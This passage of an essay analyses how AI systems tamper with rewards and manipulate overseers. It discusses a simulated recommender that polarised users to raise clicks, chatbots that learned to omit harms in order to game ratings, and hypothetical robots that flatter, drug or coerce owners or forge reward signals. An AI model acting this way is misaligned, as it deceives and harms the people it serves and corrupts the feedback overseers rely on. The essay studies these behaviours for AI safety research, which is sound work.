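| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, with an average of 1.055. Right-wing users become more likely to click on right-wing posts in the same way when they see left-wing posts, and the centrist user's probabilities never change. No probability can exceed 0.75, a limit that Evans and Kasirzadeh chose arbitrarily to keep users from clicking on everything. They based these increases on research in which people who saw a lot of content from the opposing side often became more polarised.

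They trained the recommender with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each state, and drew a user at random for every episode. A version that uses a deep neural network would suit a real platform better, but they avoided it because it might have settled on a harmless policy even when tampering earned more. They note that simple Q-learning provably converges to the policy that earns the most reward. However, the proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and the example of Alice and Bob shows that a record of clicks does not.

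After training, they ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user and compared the recommender with two baselines. One baseline chose sources at random throughout. The other chose at random for the first third of each episode, then always recommended the source with the highest average reward so far.

With the two left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the episode testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, even though they rarely clicked on these. It then showed mostly left-wing posts, which they had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user is a useful partial control, because the polarisation rule did not apply to them and the recommender showed them posts in proportion to their initial preferences. The same three phases appeared with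 four users who were not part of its training.

The tampering policy earned about as much total reward as the second baseline, which polarised users only by accident, through the few opposing posts in its random phase. Evans and Kasirzadeh consider this a reason for more concern, because the recommender learned the tampering policy each time they retrained it, even though a safer policy with similar rewards was available.

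A rough calculation suggests why the gain was so small. Suppose the recommender knew from the start that it was dealing with the strong left user, and that every right-wing post had exactly the average effect. Showing 30 left-wing posts would earn about 12 clicks. Showing 11 right-wing posts first and then 19 left-wing ones would earn

0.1 × 11 + 0.4 × 1.055¹¹ × 19 ≈ 14.8.

But the recommender has to identify the user. If it divides the first quarter evenly between centrist and left-wing posts, shows only right-wing posts in the second quarter and only left-wing posts after that, it gets about 11.6 clicks. The second baseline gets about 11.7 if it settles on the left-wing source. The clicks lost in identifying the user therefore roughly cancel those gained by tampering. In an episode of 300 recommendations, that loss would hardly matter. With the user already identified, a recommender could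 get about 217 clicks by showing 12 right-wing posts first, compared with 120 from showing only left-wing posts.

The simulation shows that a standard algorithm with no model of users' preferences can discover an indirect way of influencing them, and give up immediate clicks to use it. It can't show how easily posts polarise real people, because Evans and Kasirzadeh wrote the polarisation rule themselves. They describe it as a significant simplification. For example, the effect never fades, and a user who dislikes the posts never leaves the platform. In the simulation, eleven opposing posts raise the strong left user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.4 to 0.72.

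The rule also makes tampering unusually easy to see. Only opposing posts polarise people, so the recommender has to show them posts they don't want to read in order to polarise them. Evans and Kasirzadeh could therefore recognise exploitation from the order of the recommendations, without training a second recommender in a world where preferences never change. Exploitation would be much harder to recognise this way on a platform where people become more extreme by reading what they already like.

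### Clicks, judgments and buttons

The objection is strongest for systems that count clicks. People usually click because they want to read something, and nobody has asked them to judge the recommender. If a platform wants only clicks, a polarised user's click counts as much as any other. The observed reward equals the intended reward, so the recommender has not corrupted a measurement. It may have seriously harmed the user, but it did so by achieving what its designers wanted.

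Most platforms would probably say that they want to show people something worthwhile, and this aim affects whether influencing users counts as tampering. Everitt and Hutter mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional state to get more likes. If the hypothesis is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, they conclude that present-day algorithms already tamper with their reward process. The reward process, as they use the term, includes both the reward function and the mechanism that collects its input.

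Evans and Kasirzadeh conclude that user tampering is not reward tampering, but they compare it only with tampering with the reward function. They leave out input tampering, which fits better. In Everitt and Hutter's model of input tampering, a parameter describes how the reward function's input relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. The agent tampers if it pushes this relationship outside its intended range. If a like is supposed to indicate that a post was useful, the user's mood is part of the relationship between usefulness and likes. A recommender that gets more likes by changing users' moods makes the reward function's input less accurate without changing the function itself.

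One of Evans and Kasirzadeh's own diagrams supports this reading. They describe a variant in which the reward depends on the user's visible response, such as how long they spend on an article. The variant needs a second hidden parameter, θᴿ, because people with identical records can respond differently, and the recommender's actions influence this parameter too. The reward function takes only the response as input. This is much the same structure as in input tampering, with a person in place of the camera. Evans and Kasirzadeh think the variant leaves their analysis unchanged, since all the arrows around θᵀ remain. But the diagram now includes a feature of the user that the recommender can alter and that determines the reward function's input.

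The objection does not apply to a reward model that keeps learning from people's judgments. Such a model is a reward function whose hidden parameters are the numbers it has learned. The designers want these parameters to reflect what people would approve of without manipulation. An agent that flatters people into approving worse answers changes the parameters, which fits Evans and Kasirzadeh's own description of tampering with a reward function. If the designers stop collecting judgments before they train the agent, the agent cannot change the parameters, but it can still exploit the reward model's existing mistakes.

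When a person presses a button, one could still argue that the reward function is a fixed rule that returns 1 for each press. The owner of the household robot would then be part of the environment, and drugging the owner into approving of everything would be transition tampering. But this description would count almost any influence on an overseer as a change in the environment, because some last piece of equipment always converts the person's behaviour into a number by a fixed rule. It also leaves out that the owner presses the button to report a verdict on the robot's work, whereas a reader clicks on an article to read it.

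Ratings of chatbots fall between these cases, because a program can count them as easily as clicks, but each one is a user's judgment of the chatbot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can make them rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

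Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, but it shows why a fixed counting rule does not settle the matter. The user's decision to smoke is a change in the world, as Evans and Kasirzadeh would say. The chatbot benefits because the user's good experience then affects how they judge its later messages. If the ratings are supposed to measure the quality of its advice, the chatbot has made them less accurate.

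### Does the label matter?

Calling user tampering "transition tampering" does not change what a recommender will do. The simulated recommender would have learned the same policy, and both of Evans and Kasirzadeh's definitions would still apply. Williams and colleagues call their chatbots' behaviour "feedback gaming". They attribute it to the incentive to influence the source of a reward by any available means, without first deciding whether that source belongs to the environment or the reward function.

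Whether the behaviour counts as reward tampering doesn't determine how bad it is either. Evans and Kasirzadeh call the polarisation in their simulation "obviously highly unethical" while denying that it is reward tampering. They use the distinction mainly to argue that some remedies for reward function tampering won't work when the agent manipulates users, because those remedies work only if the parameter the agent might alter has no direct effect on the next state.

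The classification affects how designers should interpret a rising reward. If a recommender has tampered with its reward, they should discount the increase, as they would a high reading from a thermometer held over a match. If it has only changed its environment, the increase is accurate, and more people really are clicking. To know which applies, the designers have to decide what the clicks were supposed to measure. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that modeling the user's cognitive state as part of the state of the world does not settle whether the user's earlier or later evaluations should count.

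The wording can also matter when somebody writes a rule. Suppose a company promised to report every case of reward tampering by its systems, then found that its recommender had been polarising people to get more likes. If the company had meant the likes to show which posts were useful, it would have to report this under Everitt and Hutter's usage, but not under Evans and Kasirzadeh's.

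## Definitions based on what the AI intends

People often distinguish manipulation from harmless influence by asking what the influencer was trying to do. If a friend compliments you and then asks for a loan, for example, you may wonder whether they meant the compliment to make you more likely to agree. If AI systems have intentions, those intentions might also distinguish manipulating an overseer from tampering with a device, regardless of where one thinks the reward function ends.

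Some definitions of manipulation require intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". To apply this definition to an AI, we need to say what it means for an AI to act deliberately.

### A definition that fits machines

*The Reasons that Agents Act* defines an outcome of an agent's action as intended if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

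In the paper's first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is £10,000 and the garage is worth £4,000 to him, so he gains £6,000 by burning it and nothing by leaving it alone. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, he would gain £10,000 by leaving the garage alone and would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If a falling tree were certain to destroy Alice's car anyway, he would still gain nothing by leaving the garage alone and would still prefer the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

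In symbols, let V(a) be the expected utility of the action the agent took, and V(a′ | o) the expected utility of another action, a′, with the outcome o guaranteed. If a′ would have been worse without the guarantee, the agent intends o when

V(a′ | o) ≥ V(a).

Sometimes no single outcome is enough to motivate an action. Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but she would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. The paper's definition therefore uses a set of outcomes that would together make the alternative just as good, and includes only the outcomes needed for that. Every outcome in the set counts as intended. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but it isn't in the set.

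The definition also counts the means to a goal as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were certain anyway.

A second example, adapted from Evans and Kasirzadeh, concerns a recommender whose user likes either comedy or drama. The recommender knows which, and can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that is addictive or suits their taste, and the recommender's utility is 1 if they watch and 0 if they don't. It can reach the maximum either by always matching the user's taste (the paper's "helpful" policy) or by always showing addictive content (the "manipulative" policy). Under either policy, the recommender intends the user to watch, because if the user were certain to watch anyway, any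 other policy would be just as good. That intention therefore cannot be what makes the second policy manipulative.

### Three ways to win approval

The same thing happens with the household robot. Suppose it values only its reward, so its utility is 1 if the reward arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose it could have stayed in its charger instead.

First, the robot tidies the room, and the owner sees this and presses the button. The robot intends the press, because it could have stayed in its charger if the press were certain anyway. It also intends the tidy room, as a means to the press, because it could have stayed there if somebody else were certain to tidy the room.

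Now suppose the robot leaves the mess and flatters its owner, who becomes lenient and presses the button. The robot intends both the leniency and the press, because the flattery would be pointless if either were certain to happen anyway. If it shorts the circuit instead, a bit in its receiver flips from 0 to 1, and it intends the flipped bit for the same reason. The owner hasn't approved of anything in this case, but the robot has obtained the signal that stands for approval, which is all it wanted from the other two methods.

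The causal influence diagram shows why the definition can't distinguish these cases by itself. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that intention has the same graphical criteria as an instrumental control incentive, the formal version of an instrumental goal. Both require a path from the agent's decision through some variable X to its utility. The two still differ, since an incentive concerns what would benefit the best policies, while intention concerns why the agent chose its policy. But neither restricts what X can be, so a path through an owner's mood counts just as a path through a wire does.

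The robot's intentions do differ between the two cases, since it intends a lenient person in one and a flipped bit in the other, but only because it is acting on different things. Imagine instead a robot that sends written repair reports to graders it never sees. Some graders are people and some are programs, and both kinds adjust their standards in response to the reports. The robot finds that if it keeps describing cracks as "normal wear", its grader gradually becomes more lenient. It neither knows nor cares which kind of grader it has. Intention depends on how an agent represents the world, so the robot's intention is the same with either kind. If corrupting a person is a different kind of act from corrupting a program, something other than the robot's intention must make it so.

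### Choosing the variables and the alternative

What an agent intends also depends on how we model its situation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* builds on an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They distinguish intending to affect a variable from intending to bring about a particular value of it. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die, even if the patient does.

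One definition says that an agent intends a variable to take a particular value only if that value is the best one the agent thinks possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* criticises this condition. If the recommender does best when the user falls asleep with the app running, it would count as intending this, even though it has no influence over when people fall asleep.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a version of the trolley problem to show that the choice of variables matters. Someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it can reach five other people. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intended to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person intended his death.

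The same choice arises for overseers. Suppose a robot drugs its owner to get one approval and has no use for later ones, but the drug also permanently damages the owner's judgment. The robot intended the damage if we model the approval and the damage as one event, but not if we model them separately. The same is true of a robot that overloads a sensor to get one high reading and burns it out, so the choice isn't specific to human overseers.

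What an agent intends also depends on which alternative action we compare its choice with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. Similarly, suppose our robot tidies the room and flatters its owner, and both help it win approval. Compared with tidying in silence, the only means it intends is the owner's good mood. This comparison is useful for singling out the flattery, but it would single out a forged signal in the same way, and we had to know in advance that tidying in silence was the honest option.

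### Four hard cases

Some flattery involves no plan, as with the robot that compliments its owner out of habit. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They want to exclude a system that manipulates someone by chance while trying random actions. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, also finds it hard to see how an agent could intend the results of an action it takes only to find out what will happen. But he thinks learning algorithms with no explicit model of the future still plan implicitly, since the rewards they learn to expect carry information about later states.

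*The Reasons that Agents Act* proposes testing such cases by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Researchers had trained one agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, which suggests that it had not been running there for the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course. By the same test, if the complimenting robot carries on even when the owner has already pressed the button, it is probably acting out of habit rather than to get the button pressed.

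The experiment can mislead, however, because telling a system that an outcome is certain may also change other things. GPT-4, an older language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. The added sentence probably made GPT-4 recognise what it was translating, or give more weight to avoiding harm, yet the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Telling a chatbot "I already approve of your answer" might have similar side effects.

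Even a perfect test of whether an AI's behavior is planned or habitual would not separate influencing people from interfering with devices. A cleaning robot could acquire a habit of brushing against a loose cable because this once raised its reward. If the flattery doesn't count as tampering because the AI didn't plan it, then neither does brushing against the cable.

Another agent might care only about sincere approval. It would never short the circuit, because that wouldn't win its owner's approval, and if we guaranteed the reward signal without the approval, it would still seek the approval. For this agent, intention does seem to separate people from hardware. But it would still have a reason to drug its owner or implant false memories, because the resulting approval would be sincere. If tampering required an intention to raise the reward signal, nothing this agent did to its owner would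 count as tampering.

An appealing goal would not remove an AI's intention to manipulate its overseers. Ashton describes an English case in which a man bribed a mayor because he wanted to expose corruption. The court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official.

The agent that wants sincere approval cares about an earlier stage of the reward channel and ignores a later one. An agent could do the same when no person is involved. For example, it could want a thermometer to read 20 degrees and have no interest in the reward that follows. It would hold a match under the thermometer but would never edit the reward. We can tell from each agent's intention which stage it is aiming at, which is a person in the first case and a thermometer in the second.

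Definitions based on intent can also include too much, because honest persuaders intend to change minds too. A robot that has cleaned the floor properly and opens the curtains so that its owner can see this intends to change the owner's verdict, just as a flatterer does. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that orders a student's maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't try to change what the student believes. If we counted every intended change of mind as manipulation, we would have to include good teaching. If we treated devices the same way, we would also have to include wiping the dust from a camera so that it records a clean floor. People disagree about benign interference with equipment too, for instance when a model edits its reward code only to fix an error.

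Finally, an agent may be reckless about how it wins approval. A chatbot might send whichever reply it predicts will be rated highest, without representing why users rate replies highly. Some replies get high ratings because they are accurate, and others because they make the user less critical. If the chatbot doesn't aim to make users less critical and its predictions take no account of that effect, it can't intend the effect under any of these definitions, because they all require the agent to foresee the result in some way.

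If the chatbot does foresee the effect, further categories from criminal law could apply. Ashton explains that a person "obliquely" intends a side effect if they know it is almost certain to accompany what they are aiming at. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends to kill the passengers, even if the bomb is unreliable, because the passengers will almost certainly die if it works. *The Reasons that Agents Act* deliberately excludes such side effects, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds them to definitions of this type and doesn't require knowing the agent's utility function.

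Recklessness is a weaker standard than oblique intent. Under the American Model Penal Code, which Ashton quotes, a reckless person consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator need only intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. Recklessness fits the chatbot well if it has some estimate of the risk. But Ashton points out that recklessness is in some ways harder to prevent than intent, because someone outside the system has to decide which risks are reasonable. Small risks also add up. If each reply has a one in a thousand chance of lowering a user's standards, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand replies will do so.

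A robot can be just as reckless with hardware as with a person, for example by tugging at a tangled cable that it knows may be attached to its reward sensor. Neither recklessness nor planning depends on whether the thing at risk is a person.

### Counting only some routes

The best fix is to count an intention to win approval as interference only when the agent intends to change the overseer's verdict by some means other than the quality of its work. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, draws a similar distinction between persuasion and manipulation. Persuasion can work through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate, while manipulation often exploits weaknesses in how people judge.

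The revised definition must also allow accurate evidence about the work, since opening the curtains doesn't make the floor any cleaner. A practical test is whether the same conduct would have improved the verdict on bad work. Opening the curtains on a filthy floor would make the verdict worse, but flattery would still improve it. In the earlier repair example, flattery improved the verdict on failed repairs far more than on successful ones.

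| What the robot does | What it intends as a means | Would this improve the verdict on bad work? |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies the room | A tidy room | No, it improves the work |
| Opens the curtains on a clean floor | An owner who can see the floor | No |
| Wipes dust from the camera over a clean floor | A camera that records the floor accurately | No |
| Flatters the owner | A lenient owner | Yes |
| Forges the signal | A flipped bit | Yes |

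The repair classifies honest persuasion correctly, and it also identifies drugging an owner to obtain sincere approval as interference. It groups the curtains with the camera and the flattery with the forged signal, so each group includes an effect on a person and an effect on a device. The repair separates honest work from interference, but it does not distinguish manipulating an overseer from tampering with hardware.

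We need to apply the test to a robot's whole policy rather than to single remarks. A trusting owner who hears "I fixed the kettle" will believe it whether or not it is true. The remark is honest because the robot would not have made it if the kettle were still broken. Looking at the whole policy also helps us detect selective truth-telling. Carroll and colleagues note that someone can keep you off a plane by telling you only about real crashes. Similarly, a robot that reports its successes accurately and never mentions its failures has a policy that would make bad work look good.

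One could go further and reserve "manipulation" for forbidden routes that run through a person's mind. This may be a useful way to separate the flattery from the forged signal, but the distinction depends on where the route goes and would hold even if the robot had no intentions.

Removing the word "intends" from the repaired definition changes little. The table stays the same, and the main difference is that the definition also covers unplanned flattery and the unplanned habit of brushing against the cable. The definition also needs a standard of good work that the robot's intentions can't supply. For a companion robot, for example, a kind remark might be part of the job.

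### Covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might use: the system's incentive to influence people, its intent, the covertness of the influence and the harm it does. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, because a system may not act on it, and a system with random settings could in principle manipulate people by accident. Language models may also learn manipulation by imitating the novels and internet posts in their training data. And an approval-seeking robot has an incentive to do honest work as well as to flatter.

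Covertness is a more promising criterion. Carroll and colleagues define it as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person meaningfully agrees to it and coercion if not. This gives the right answer when the robot opens the curtains. It also explains what is wrong with much manipulation, since people can't resist or consent to an influence they don't know about.

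But not all manipulation is covert. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of a guilt trip, which can work on someone who knows what is happening. A robot could sigh every time its owner withheld approval, and the owner might give in while resenting it. Franklin and colleagues conclude that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but can't define it. The robot that held its owner's records hostage did so openly. That would count as coercion, but it corrupted the reward as thoroughly as any secret method.

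Plenty of harmless influence is covert, too. Few people know how a search engine orders its results, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that many AI systems may already count as covert because nobody understands them well. Awareness is also difficult to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. And awareness may not protect people. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that people can become emotionally attached to a chatbot even when a label tells them it is a machine, and cites evidence that such labels can increase their trust in it.

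Covertness also can't distinguish manipulating people from tampering with devices. If covertness requires a victim who could have noticed, it applies only to people, because a thermometer is never aware of anything. But an overseer deciding whether to rely on a reward mainly needs to know whether anyone responsible for the channel knows about the interference. By that standard, both kinds of interference can be secret, as with flattery or a forged signal, and both can be open, as when a robot sulks to influence its overseer or bangs its reward button against a wall.

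Harm is hard to apply as a criterion for a different reason, which is that it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. Comparing people with how they were at the start doesn't work, since people change anyway and many changes are good for them. Researchers have tried to estimate how people's preferences would have shifted without the system, but it is unclear what "without the system" means for a recommender, which might have been replaced by a competitor's or by posts in date order. The natural change might also have been bad, since people become polarised even without a recommender.

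Even a perfect measure of harm would put the boundary of tampering in the wrong place. A robot that flatters a gloomy owner might do them good, and a robot that short-circuits its remote might harm nobody, but in both cases the reward no longer reflects the work. A robot could also clean the floor with a product that slowly makes its owner ill, which would be harmful but wouldn't interfere with the owner's judgment of how clean the floor is.

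### What intention is still good for

None of this makes intention useless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat it as one ingredient of moral responsibility, alongside causation and blameworthiness. They define blameworthiness separately, by comparing what the agent did, a, with an alternative, a′. If δ is the amount by which a made a bad outcome more likely than a′ would have, and c is the cost of each action to the agent, then the blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

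δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N,

where a larger N means that we accept cost less readily as an excuse. For instance, if flattery raises the chance that an owner approves a bad repair from 10% to 60%, δ is 0.5. If honesty would have cost the robot 2 units more and N is 10, its blameworthiness is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The formula doesn't include intention, so we could apply it to reckless flattery as well as to deliberate flattery. We could even use the probabilities that the agent ought to have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would do this for a doctor who prescribed a dangerous drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings. But most people would judge a deliberate flatterer more harshly than a careless one, and a theory of responsibility that ignored intention wouldn't account for this. This leaves open whether it makes sense to blame a robot at all. Carroll and colleagues insist that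 describing a system as having intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

Intention also matters because some laws depend on it. Ashton gives the example of spoofing, which is placing orders on a financial market with the intent to cancel them before anyone can trade on them, to mislead others about supply and demand. Placing and cancelling orders is otherwise legal, so without some account of intention, a court could not tell a trading algorithm that spoofs from one that cancels orders for other reasons. Carroll and colleagues point out that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

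European law on AI has moved between the two approaches. The AI Act text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, quoted by Franklin and colleagues, refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques but includes those that have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. Krook, relying on a recital in the Parliament's draft, argues that the Act treats an outcome as intended if it was reasonably foreseeable. Such a rule could cover a chatbot that learned to flatter without any plan, if the flattery was reasonably foreseeable.

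Developers and capable systems could try to work around a legal test based on intention. Ashton's definition, for example, requires that the agent had a choice. He imagines an algorithm that deliberately narrows its future options to one, so that it has no alternative when it causes the harm and, under the definition, does not act intentionally. He therefore also defines a form of intent that applies earlier, when the agent commits itself to a later action.

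Perhaps the best reason to keep the concept is that intentions help predict what a system will do next. In another demonstration from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, the researchers told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". When the user suggested a banana for breakfast unprompted, GPT-4 agreed and stopped steering the conversation, but when the user suggested an apple, GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. An observer who knew what GPT-4 intended could have predicted both responses.

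Knowing what a robot intends would also help someone who has to protect a reward channel. If engineers block one route to the reward, a robot that intends to get it may look for another, while a robot acting only from habit probably won't.

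## Definitions based on what the designers intended

The robot's designers trusted the reward because they expected the inspector to look at the parts and the gauge to register the pressure. Perhaps an agent tampers whenever it disrupts an arrangement its designers were relying on. This definition doesn't refer to the robot's aims, so it would cover flattery that the robot never planned.

Everitt and Hutter define an agent as tampering with its reward function if it influences the function by making a condition fail that the designers assumed would hold. The people who write or train the function make these assumptions, often without saying so, and hope that under the assumed conditions the function in use will match the intended one, at least eventually. They typically assume that the agent will leave the code alone and will not interfere with the feedback that trains the reward function.

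Whether a change counts as input tampering depends on the range the designers intended for the relationship between the reward function's input and the world. This range allows for harmless changes. For example, if a robot and its reward function share a camera, the relationship changes every time the robot turns its head.

### A grid with a user in it

A revised version of the rocks-and-diamonds game shows how the conditions work. The reward is still a × diamonds + b × rocks, and stepping on a number's tile still flips its sign. The designers want diamonds, but they have mistakenly set a to −1 and b to 1 initially, so the agent is rewarded for collecting rocks. A tile marked "user" corrects the mistake by setting a to 1 and b to −1 when the agent visits it. The designers' conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the tiles that hold a and b.

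With one diamond and two rocks on the board, the agent has these options, among others:

| What the agent does | a | b | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and collects the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Walks around the user and collects the rocks | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Walks around the user, flips a and collects everything | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

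An agent that maximises its observed reward prefers the last option, though Everitt and Hutter also describe designs for agents that would visit the user and leave the tiles alone. In the middle option, the agent alters nothing, since a and b keep their starting values, but it has still tampered, because the designers were counting on it to pass the user.

Everitt and Hutter give two reasons why the standard model, a Markov decision process, cannot show whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. It doesn't specify which part of the environment is the reward function, and it doesn't record what the designers expected.

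The same grid could also describe a trading game. The numbers a and b are the market values of diamonds and rocks, the tile marked "user" is a dealer who resets them, and the other two tiles let a trader move the market. Every step has the same effect and earns the same amount as before. But a trader who avoids the dealer until the rocks are sold is not tampering with anything.

The input tampering game needs similar help from the designers. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Each visit to a special tile sticks a picture of a diamond over part of the camera lens. After four visits, every square the agent looks at seems to contain a diamond, so it can collect the maximum reward by looking at an empty goal area.

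Everitt and Hutter point out that defining this kind of tampering as a change in how the camera responds to the world would miss obvious cases. If an agent holds a picture in front of its camera, the camera still records whatever is in front of it. The picture corrupts the input only in relation to the features that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are, and someone has to specify those features.

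### Conditions for a mind

In the grid, the designers can state their conditions in one sentence. Formally, the conditions are a set of state-action pairs, which one could list in full. If the component is a person, the list would have to cover everything a robot might say or show to that person, in every mood they might be in.

The designers can't simplify the list by forbidding all influence, because there is no neutral way to ask a person for a verdict. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form their preferences when asked about them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. Their answers also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them.

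Designers sometimes influence overseers on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to compare clips of behaviour the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Most algorithms assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. An algorithm could instead assume that they prefer the clip with less "regret", meaning the one whose decisions were closer to the best ones available.

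These rules can give different results. In the paper's driving game, a car loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Two clips each last three moves and start six moves from the goal, so the best possible total from the start is 50 − 6 = 44. In the first clip, the car drives away from the goal and picks up a coin, and in the second, it drives straight towards the goal.

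| | Total reward in the clip | Best total still available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives away and picks up a coin | −2 | 41 | 44 − 39 = 5 |
| Drives towards the goal | −3 | 47 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

Under the usual formula, the probability of choosing the first clip is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is its advantage over the second. Someone who judges by total reward has d = 1 and picks the first clip 73% of the time. Someone who judges by regret has d = −5 and picks it less than 1% of the time, even though both people may want exactly the same things from a car.

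Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people followed a rule closely if they saw the relevant numbers or had training in it. Changing only the wording of the question had a less consistent effect. The researchers wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. In terms of the 2018 model of the overseer, both their interventions and the drug that makes an overseer approve of anything change H but not u.

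A robot could also give the raters the same lesson in judging by regret, word for word, because judging this way favours its clips. This would help the designers if they wanted the raters to judge by regret, but it would be tampering with the raters' feedback if the designers wanted them to judge by total reward. The lesson has the same effect on the raters' minds in both cases, so studying the raters could not show whether the robot had tampered.

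### Writing the list

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, describes manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may change people's beliefs and actions by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. It may also appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not use bribery to convince people that something is true, or exploit psychological weaknesses and biases.

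This covers the obvious cases, but applying it takes judgment. Suppose someone's pet has died of a preventable illness and they ask whether they could have done something differently. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to falsely tell them that they couldn't have done anything. Claude may instead point out that things are clearer in hindsight and that their grief reflects how much they cared. Yet the same document forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis, so Claude has to recognise when its choice of emphasis is kind and when it is misleading. Context also matters, because a one-sided argument is fine in a persuasive essay the user asked for but could be deceptive as sincere advice.

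If we replace Everitt and Hutter's conditions with this list, an AI tampers with an overseer when it influences them by a means the list doesn't allow. Anyone who accepts the list should accept this definition, but it adds nothing to the list. If two designers disagree about whether a robot may sigh when its owner withholds approval, they will also disagree about whether sighing is tampering, and the definition gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

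A gauge also needs a list of permitted influences, but engineers can usually work it out from the gauge's purpose, which is to give readings that match the pressure. The same method works up to a point for a factory inspector, whose verdicts should match the condition of the parts.

But suppose that the inspector wrongly believes a certain kind of scratch is dangerous, and that the robot uses flattery instead of test results to change their mind. The inspector's verdicts are now more accurate. If a robot had made a gauge more accurate by knocking it, an engineer would probably check the readings and be satisfied. Many people would still object to how the robot treated the inspector. We can't use the purpose of the inspection to decide whether they are right.

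### The unwelcome inspector

Stuart Armstrong's *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019) makes the dependence on designers' wishes explicit. Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that wireheading is not a natural category and exists only relative to some goal. He imagines that we invite a person to test an AI we have built. The person should press a button if the AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on the button. The AI tricks the person into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading.

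Armstrong then adds that the person is a meddlesome government inspector whom we want to keep away from our research, and that we want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave. The AI's software and behaviour are the same as before, but it has now done exactly what we wanted, because the button press is now the goal itself, rather than a stand-in for good behaviour as it was originally. Everitt asked in a comment whether this was like the idea that being an agent depends on the observer's stance, and Armstrong agreed that it was, to some extent.

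The example is a good argument against identifying tampering from behaviour alone, but it also shows that tampering and manipulation are different. The AI tricks the inspector in both versions. If the AI's owners approved of the trick, a definition based on the designers' wishes may not count it as tampering, but the inspector has still been manipulated and has about as much reason to object.

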